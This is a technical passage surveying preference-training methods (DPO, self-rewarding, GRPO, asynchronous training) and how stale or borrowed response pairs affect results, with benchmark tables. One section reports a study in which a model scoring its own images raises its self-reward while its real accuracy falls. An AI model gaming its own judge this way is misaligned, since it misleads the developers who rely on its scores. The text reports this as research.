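Self-rewarding training differs because the latest model writes both responses and judges them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the score gap between chosen and rejected responses, as measured by an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. They prove that the difference between the gradients for the two responses is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of them, so it vanishes as the responses converge. Adam can still turn small gradients into large steps, so the nearly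 random labels on such similar responses may be the greater danger.

The proposed remedy, *anchored rejection*, samples seven responses from the current model and seven from the starting model. The chosen response is the current model's best. The rejected response is the worst of all fourteen, and as training proceeds it usually comes from the starting model. A second step trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and replaces the chosen response with the future model's best if that scores higher. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

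| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Anchored rejection | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Anchored rejection and future model | 19.07 | 29.44 | not run | not run |

The age of the responses probably accounts for most of anchored rejection's gain in later rounds, although the method also chooses from twice as many candidates. In round 1, when the current model and the starting model are the same, the extra candidates added only 0.6 points, compared with a gain of 10.1 points in round 3. Part of the gain came from longer answers, and correcting for length reduced the advantage in round 4 from 9.4 points to 5.8. The full method raised a 70-billion-parameter model's win rate by less than one point, so the benefit may be smaller for strong models.

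These results contradict the idea that a rejected response has to resemble what the policy writes now. The chosen responses were new in every round, so the results don't show that training can do without new samples.

In the four-response example, the old pair does harm because its chosen response is out of date. When the starting policy writes both responses, their rewards differ by 1.08 points on average. When the k = 2 policy writes both, they differ by only 0.48. Pairing the k = 2 policy's responses with the starting policy's gives average rewards of 2.69 and 1.00, a difference of 1.69. A unit step on the old C–D pair lowers the average reward at k = 2. If the developer keeps D but replaces C with A, the same step raises the average reward from 2.69 to 2.87, almost as much as a fresh A–B pair does.

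### How much the chosen response matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. When the best response was always chosen, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected one varied. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. With identical chosen responses, a wider difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

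The starting points differ, which is why this seems to conflict with the large gains from anchored rejection. The rejected responses in these datasets were already clearly worse than the chosen ones, whereas in self-rewarding training the difference had nearly disappeared. Making a rejected response even worse adds little once the judge can easily tell it from the chosen one.

The paper also analyses training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy writes a new rejected response at every update. If β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. Lowering the rejected responses' log-probabilities then has no effect on average, because

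$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The only remaining effects are an increase in the chosen response's probability and a small pull towards the reference model. Online DPO of this kind is therefore almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the experiments, the two methods had similar AlpacaEval scores, 37.6 and 35.8 with one dataset and 19.0 and 18.7 with another.

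Rejected responses from an older model don't cancel in this way, because the policy no longer produces them with the same probabilities. Lowering the probability of slightly old responses therefore moves the policy away from the old model's distribution, while perfectly fresh ones contribute almost nothing in this setting. SPIN's rejected responses age within each iteration, which may help explain why it improved a model that further fine-tuning on the same answers made worse. The cancellation doesn't occur when the chosen responses are also fresh, as in ordinary online DPO, because the judge's selection then makes the chosen and rejected responses differ systematically.

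Replacing 10% of a dataset with pairs containing the policy's own rejected responses still raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, though replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the same 10% change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. These results support using some fresh rejected responses, but they also suggest that such responses can't make up for poor chosen ones.

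### What a pair from two other models can teach

A pair can be useful even when the policy wrote neither response and already writes better ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter model used 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The policy learned the direction of the difference between the two responses and went well past both, which also shows how far DPO can overshoot.

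They prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple model that classifies inputs using a list of weights. The student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Suppose the teachers' weights have cosine similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 with the ideal weights, and the student's have 0.6, so both teachers are worse than the student. After scaling both teachers' weights to length 1, subtracting the weaker teacher's from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.2 in the ideal direction. With many dimensions, the teachers' remaining errors rarely reinforce the student's. Training has to stop before the student starts to fit those errors.

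The approach also worked on a full-scale dataset when Geng and colleagues trained the openly available Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 271,000 prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response, a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, and no judge compared them. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's original preference data, which was made with much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised it to 63.0.

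When Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved until the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping once they were as good as those of the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the chosen response mattered more, but its largest effects were on AlpacaEval, and its scores for knowledge and mathematics changed much less. Two pairings made results worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

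*Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the method, using pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, alongside other pairs judged by GPT models. Because larger models write longer answers, it limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in the chat data.

Length is one example of a wider problem. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can learn to tell the models apart instead of learning what makes a response good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single stylistic habit gives away. If the two models show the habit in fractions p_c and p_r of their responses, a classifier that looks at nothing else can identify the chosen response with accuracy

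$$\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove the cue.

In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.80 points on average from a dataset written by many models and ranked by a judge. It lost 0.14 points on average from datasets that each paired responses from two models and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. Using more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. These results limit how widely Geng and colleagues' success applies, but they don't show that the responses had to come from the policy, since the better dataset was also borrowed.

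The same weakness could affect anchored rejection. Its chosen responses come from the latest model and most of its rejected ones from the first, so any trait acquired in between, such as a tendency toward longer responses, becomes a way to tell chosen from rejected. When the same model writes both responses, only the judge's selection can make such a trait more common among the chosen ones.

Delta learning shows that a useful pair need not come from the current policy's distribution. The experiments compared only fixed datasets, so they don't show whether fresh pairs would have done even better.

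### Strong and weak starting models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared borrowed pairs with the policy's own over two rounds of DPO and found that which worked better depended on the model. The borrowed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. One preference model labelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling can't explain the results. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates.

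| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Borrowed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Borrowed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then borrowed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained extensively, improved more with its own responses in every comparison. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three models, did better with borrowed responses, though its scores changed little. Zephyr gained most from borrowed pairs in the first round, when its own responses were much less useful. Training on its own responses after that added another 12.5 points.

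Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from high-quality examples. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of the responses' source, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs and less than half as much as UltraFeedback's. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Quality therefore explains much of the second-round improvement, but Zephyr's own pairs still added about four points more.

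Their test for choosing between the two sources needs no training. The judge compares the policy's responses with the borrowed ones, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. The policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test chose correctly for all three starting models. It made one mistake, on Zephyr after a round of training on the model's own responses. The test compares the quality of the answers and ignores their age. It identifies the limit that coverage theory predicts, where sampling from the current policy helps little because the policy rarely writes anything good.

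### One offline round for an expensive agent

Sampling costs much more when the model has to take actions, such as searching the web, to produce a response. A research agent may run a dozen searches before it answers a question. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, tried online reinforcement learning with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

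They then built an agent without online training. After fine-tuning the model on 33,000 successful research sessions, they had it attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and they paired the two best with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. One round of DPO on these pairs raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Collecting the pairs also required searches, but only once.

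The resulting agent, OffSeeker, beat WebExplorer-8B, a similar-sized agent trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. One of the losses was on a Chinese web-browsing test, where OffSeeker scored 26.6 and WebExplorer 31.8. The two agents had different training data. Zhou and colleagues didn't try refreshing the pairs, and a second round might have helped. Still, OffSeeker shows that one round of pairs from the model's own starting point can be enough to compete, which limits the practical case for refreshing but doesn't contradict the theory behind it.

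### Loss of variety and decay of the judge

Frequent refreshing can also make the model a worse source of pairs. Its responses may become less varied, as Lanchantin and colleagues saw in their refreshed mathematics runs. Wang and colleagues blame a similar loss of variety for the shrinking difference between self-rewarded responses.

The judge can fail even when the responses remain varied. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that both produce and interpret images, and can therefore score their own pictures. They trained one with GRPO, which samples new images throughout training, and rewarded it according to its own score of how well each image matched its prompt. Three separately trained preference models served as outside judges.

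A frozen judge's rank correlation with the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy's own scores kept rising while its accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, fell by 7.6 points. The images remained varied and looked normal but got details of the prompt wrong, such as turning a white truck into a van. GenEval accuracy fell by 9.4 points when the judge shared the parameters being trained, because each update to the image generator also altered the judge.

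Retraining the judge on its own labels didn't solve the problem. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers retrained it on the latest images, which it had labelled itself, and froze it again. Its agreement with the panel recovered briefly each time, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. A different reward, based on how well the model could remove noise from its images, reduced variety much more but left GenEval scores almost unchanged. Loss of variety and decay of the judge are therefore separate problems, and a developer who monitors only variety could miss the judge's decay.

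Every image in these runs was fresh, so stale samples can't have caused the decline. New responses help only while the judge can still assess them, as iterative DPO with badly corrupted labels also showed. Even a small amount of outside evidence was an effective remedy. Chen and Pan froze the judge after a short warm-up and had the panel score one image in sixteen, mostly those where the judge seemed to have drifted. The resulting model did better on two benchmarks than one trained with a comparable outside judge scoring every image. The study covers images and reinforcement learning, so the figures may not carry over to preference pairs in text, but self-rewarding language models have the same closed loop. Old pairs labelled by people or by a separate judge avoid this loop, because further training can't change their labels.

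## Keeping pairs useful without sampling at every step

Several methods can keep training pairs useful without pausing training to sample new responses after every update. They change different parts of the training loop, so they have different drawbacks, and a developer can combine some of them.

| Remedy | What changes | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous training | Generation overlaps with training | Continuous, slightly behind the policy |
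| Partial refreshing | Only some responses are new | Reduced |
| Reweighting | How much each old pair counts | None |
| Moving the reference model | The point from which the loss measures change | None |
| A loss for outdated human edits | How the policy uses the chosen response | None, after one response per prompt at the start |

### Generating and training at the same time

Noukhovitch and colleagues timed online DPO synchronously and in their asynchronous loop, where generation and training overlap. They report the mathematics times in minutes but give no unit for the chatbot times.

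| Task and model | Score, synchronous → asynchronous | Time | Time saved | Added speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% → 57.2% | 230 → 142 | 38% | 62% |
| School mathematics, Rho-1B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 218 → 129 | 41% | 69% |

The chatbot and mathematics runs sped up by about the same amount, although the paper describes them as 38% and 68% faster. The first figure is the share of time saved, and the second is the increase in speed. A 68% increase in speed saves about 40% of the time.

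If generating a batch takes g seconds and training on it takes t, overlapping the two speeds up training by a factor of at most

$$\frac{g+t}{\max(g,t)}$$

which never exceeds 2. The chatbot took 21 seconds to generate a batch and 33 to train on it, so its limit was 1.64, and the measured factor was 1.62. Both chatbot runs used one processor with the fast generation library and seven for training, so the overlap explains the gain. The mathematics comparison is less clean. Its synchronous run followed a setup that generated responses with the slow training library, so part of the speed-up probably came from better software.

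Some processors still sit idle when g and t differ. For a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, training took twice as long as generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare time to sample four summaries per post instead of two, and trained on the best and worst of the four. The reward gap within each pair roughly doubled, and the model needed half as many updates to reach the same win rate. Training was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but the policy drifted further from its starting point.

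### Refreshing only some responses

A developer can also generate less. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, found that generation took 71.8% of the time in iterative DPO, training took 28.1%, and scoring with a reward model took 0.1%. Reusing a random half of the responses made the model markedly worse at following instructions, so they chose which responses to replace:

1. The policy writes two responses to every prompt, and a reward model scores them.
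2. The developer trains on these pairs and ranks the prompts by reward.
3. The updated policy writes new responses only for the lowest-ranked prompts. The other prompts keep their stored pairs.
4. The developer trains on the new and stored pairs together, ranks the prompts again and returns to step 3.

Poor responses should have more room to improve. Between two iterations, the lower-ranked half of the prompts supplied 68.6% of the total gain in reward. Some of that gain may be luck. If a prompt ranks low because the policy happened to write two bad responses, new ones would score better even without training. The ranking also compares rewards across prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A low score may therefore reflect a hard prompt rather than room for the policy to improve.

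The comparison with random selection is better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three iterations using 48,000 prompts, and had GPT-4 judge responses to 300 test prompts. Replacing the lowest-ranked responses worked better than replacing the same number at random. Replacing the lowest-ranked 70% did about as well as replacing every response. Replacing 50% also did about as well, but only with a modified DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs with a large reward gap.

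If a fraction ρ of the responses is new, each iteration takes 0.282 + 0.718ρ of the time it would take with all new responses. Training is then 1.27 times as fast at ρ = 0.7 and 1.56 times as fast at ρ = 0.5, which matches the speed-ups in the paper. The saving is smaller when generation takes up less of the time. If generation took a third of it, replacing half the responses would make training 1.2 times as fast.

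*SoPo* (2024), which trains models to generate human motion from text descriptions, refreshes only one side of each pair. It pairs a stored preferred motion with a rejected one that the current model has just generated. The stored motion is a good example that the model might not produce itself, and the fresh one shows the model's current mistakes. According to *SoPo*, purely offline DPO overfits its fixed pairs, while purely online DPO suffers from biased sampling. On a measure of the mismatch between text and motion, the method improved two models by 3.25% and 2.91%, compared with 0.76% and 0.66% for an earlier preference method.

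SPIN uses the same arrangement for text, with dataset answers as the chosen responses. *WPO* also finds that the policy's own responses matter more as rejected responses than as chosen ones. Cai and colleagues, however, got better results with smaller models' failures, so the advantage of fresh rejected responses may depend on the chosen responses they are paired with.

### Reweighting old pairs

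WPO was designed to imitate fresh sampling without generating anything. Suppose a developer repeatedly sampled two responses from the current policy and kept them only if the dataset already contained a label for that pair. Each stored pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. WPO gets the same effect by multiplying the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma(m)$$

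The weights w come from the current policy, but the gradient treats them as constants, so training can't reduce the loss just by making both responses unlikely. In practice, WPO computes the weights from the average probability per token.

If the average is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the pair's weight is 0.30. If the rejected response's average later falls to 0.2, the weight falls to 0.12, so the pair counts 40% as much as before. Without the averaging, the same drop over a 100-token rejected response would have cut the pair's weight by a factor of about 10⁴⁰.

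The average also depends on how confident the policy is, since even its own responses have low token probabilities when many continuations are reasonable. By default, WPO divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. If two possible tokens each have probability 0.5, both get 0.5/0.5 = 1. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, they get 1.10 and 0.12. A typical response from the policy therefore has a weight close to 1, however confident the policy is.

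*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic, but shows that an exact correction would divide the current policy's probability by the sampling model's. Without that division, common responses count twice, because they appear often in the dataset and also receive a high weight. In the four-response example, the starting policy writes six C–D pairs for every A–B pair. Weighting by whole-response probability would give C–D pairs 36 times the influence of A–B pairs at the start of training, when the data are fresh and need no correction.

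The heuristic still improved scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-corrected win rates, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO on other models' responses | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO on other models' responses | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO with the policy's own responses added | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO with the policy's own responses added | 42.0 | 45.8 |

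Reweighting off-policy pairs raised DPO's scores by 3.8 and 5.6 points, while including the policy's own responses raised them by 17.3 and 16.0. The new responses also came with new labels, so freshness alone doesn't explain the larger gains. On MT-Bench, reweighting the off-policy pairs raised scores by only 0.01 and 0.04. These pairs were off-policy from the start, so the experiment doesn't test reweighting on pairs that became stale during training.

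Reweighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks, so it doesn't solve poor coverage. It may also suppress useful pairs. Anchored rejection and delta learning both benefit from responses that the current policy rarely writes, and WPO would give those responses little weight. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* points out, WPO keeps DPO's relative margin, so the chosen response can still lose probability. Gradient gating, by contrast, weakens only the gradient on a rare rejected response, and SAGE selects pairs by their margins.

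### What moving the reference model can fix

Moving the reference model restores the weight of saturated pairs, and it accounted for much of BPO's advantage on summaries.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* measures the effect with responses refreshed every eight updates in every run. Its method, GGPO, adjusts each response's reward by subtracting β times the response's log-ratio to the reference model. It then trains the policy to make the adjusted rewards equal for all responses to the same prompt. AGRO, an earlier method, has the same aim but minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 8,000 updates.

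| Method | Fixed reference | Moved every 320 updates | Moved every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGPO | 33.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.5 | 42.4 |

Moving the reference was essential for GGPO but made no real difference to GRPO. One possible reason is that GGPO's gradient divides the upward push among correct responses, giving more to those that have gained less since the reference was last reset. If one correct response has gained five nats more than another, it receives about 1/148 as much of the push. Resetting the reference makes the shares equal again.

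Moving the reference each round weakens the restraint on the policy, because the changes from successive rounds compound. If every round reached its exact optimum, moving the reference every 160 updates, which gives 50 rounds, would reduce the effective penalty from 0.01 to 0.0002. Real training falls short of that optimum, but a developer who relies on the penalty to guard against a flawed reward model would still lose much of that protection.

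Updating the reference also can't make old responses typical of the current policy. In another GGPO experiment, the policy trained on a fixed pool of responses while the reference kept updating on its usual schedule. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.0% to 59.8% after 240 updates, then declined as the policy moved away from the model that generated the pool.

### Learning from outdated human edits

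Sometimes the labels are too expensive to refresh. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon's translation service. Human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, and a stronger model then replaced those systems. Collecting new edits for every model would be too expensive, but the old edits are often worse overall than the new model's own translations.

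Under one definition, a preference dataset is *stale* if, in a substantial share of examples, the chosen response is better than the current model's in a few ways and worse in all others. For example, an edited Hindi translation might use the conversational vocabulary the company wants but keep clumsy phrasing from the old system. Ordinary DPO may teach the model to imitate both. This definition concerns outdated chosen responses, whereas most research on refreshing pairs focuses on the rejected ones.

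StalePO tries to learn the difference between the edit and the original without copying either. With y_b for a translation that the new model wrote before training, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

Here r_c and r_r are the scaled log-ratios of the edit and the old system's output, each with an added term for how much the policy's next-token probabilities have changed along the response. Leaving that term aside, the first update lowers only the rejected response's probability. Once that has fallen, the loss starts to lower the edit's probability too, though it still favours a gap between the two. The last part of the loss penalises the model whenever its own translation becomes less likely than it was before training.

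Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English–Hindi edits, selected for improvements in style and punctuation, and on 10,000 unselected English–Turkish edits. A language model checked each translation for seven qualities. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of Hindi translations that passed.

| Method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
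|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the token-level term | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

Professional translators confirmed the overall improvement, with a gain of 13.8 points on all seven checks, but found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points. That is a serious drawback in translation, since accuracy covers omissions and mistranslations. For Turkish, StalePO gained 4.6 points on all seven checks, while DPO lost 0.2.

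The paper argues that all the parts of the loss are necessary, but training without the token-level term still produced half of the Hindi gain. It also argues that regenerating responses wouldn't help, because the human edits would remain outdated. That is true if only people can supply labels. The automatic checks agreed with the translators closely enough that they might be able to label new translations, but the experiments don't test this.

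### Stale samples in GRPO

Old samples pose a different danger in GRPO, which tries to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses. If an older sampling model μ wrote them, they estimate the wrong average unless each counts in proportion to its *importance weight*:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Multiplying the ratios for hundreds or thousands of tokens magnifies small differences, and a few responses can end up dominating an update. The *effective sample size* measures this:

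$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of responses when all the weights are the same, and 1 when a single response has all the weight. Suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective sample size is then about 78% of the batch for responses of 100 tokens, but only 8% for responses of 1,000.

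Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, observed this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first. Then the policy moved abruptly away from the sampling model and accuracy fell. Limiting the largest weights delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low and subtracts a baseline from the rewards to reduce noise. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old.

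On mathematics, asynchronous training with this method used 92.8 processor-hours and reached 71.6% accuracy, while synchronous training used 134.4 and reached 72.0%. Delays of more than ten updates did not make training any faster. On a task where the model used external tools, asynchronous training reduced the total from 420.2 processor-hours to 168.9, a factor of 2.5. But the asynchronous run made 220 updates instead of 300, so processor-hours per update fell only by a factor of 1.8.

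DPO doesn't need importance weights, because its loss compares two given responses and doesn't estimate an average over the policy's output. The weight DPO gives each pair, σ(−m), can't exceed one, so old pairs are more likely to gradually lose relevance than to dominate a batch. Adding the exact correction to WPO would bring GRPO's problem with importance weights into DPO, because each pair would be weighted by the product of two of them.

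Pan's GRPO runs without any correction also collapsed, so importance weights aren't the only source of trouble. The learning rate also matters. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at several sync intervals and learning rates. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before reward collapsed.

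| Learning rate | Interval of 8 | Interval of 16 | Interval of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the sync interval multiplied by the learning rate, so no interval is safe at every learning rate. When a run did collapse, the timing depended only on the learning rate, so a lower rate may just postpone the collapse. These measurements are coarse because the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh.

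This rule limits what a developer gains from longer intervals. Doubling the interval requires halving the learning rate. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all updates, the run needs twice as many updates and the same number of refreshes.

*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that training collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates when responses were 8, 16 and 32 updates old, respectively. Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions, so the policy kept making the same kind of change. GAC shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. With responses 16 updates old, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.0% to 53.7%, almost matching the 53.8% from synchronous training.

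GRPO tolerated much longer delays in the GGPO experiments. Its accuracy hardly changed up to an interval of 64, then fell to 39.0% at 128. Capped importance weights raised that to 40.7%, while GGPO, which uses no importance weights, scored 46.4%.

*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) found that how well old responses work also depends on the loss in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. A loss that weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities worked well with old responses. One that weights them by the student's started out better but deteriorated faster, because the weights changed as the student learned. With a version adapted to old responses, asynchronous distillation was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as synchronous training and about as accurate.

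### An illustrative budget

The following numbers are invented to illustrate what each schedule saves. A DPO run makes 1,000 updates, each on 64 pairs, and uses one processor to generate responses and seven to train.

- Generating a mini-batch takes 20 seconds on its own, or 12 seconds when the processor generates at least ten together.
- Labelling a mini-batch takes 2 seconds and costs 2 cents per pair.
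- Training on a mini-batch takes 30 seconds.
- Copying new parameters to the sampling model takes 5 seconds per refresh.
- Each processor costs $3 an hour, and the developer reserves all eight for the whole run.

| Schedule | Mean sample age | Hours | Processors | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0 | 15.8 | $380 | $1,280 | $1,660 |
| Semi-online, every 10 updates | 4.5 | 12.4 | $297 | $1,280 | $1,577 |
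| Batch, two rounds, one pass each | 249.5 | 12.2 | $293 | $1,280 | $1,573 |
| Batch, two rounds, two passes each | 249.5 | 10.3 | $247 | $640 | $887 |
| Asynchronous, one mini-batch at a time | 1 | 9.7 | $233 | $1,280 | $1,513 |
| Asynchronous, ten at a time | 14.5 | 8.5 | $204 | $1,280 | $1,484 |

Semi-online training takes almost the same time as batch sampling with one pass, but its responses are far fresher. Both schedules generate and label every pair once, so copying parameters every 500 updates instead of every 10 saves only about eight minutes in total. Asynchronous training with one mini-batch at a time takes 39% less time than online training, and its responses are only one update old.

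Labels make up most of the cost in every schedule. Using each pair twice saves $686 over a single pass, more than the processor bill of any schedule, though the model may learn less from repeated pairs. Partial refreshing would also reduce the labelling bill. If a cheap reward model or answer checker supplied the labels, the cheapest schedule would depend on processor time. Batch sampling could then cost the least, because the developer could release the training processors during generation and the generation processor during training. That would reduce the processor bill for one pass from $293 to about $187, below that of either asynchronous schedule.

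Longer responses change the ranking. If generation took ten times as long, asynchronous training with one mini-batch at a time would save only 13% of the online schedule's time, because the training processors would spend most of the run waiting. Semi-online training would take about 42 hours rather than 58, because it generates responses more efficiently in groups. Moving processors from training to generation would also help.
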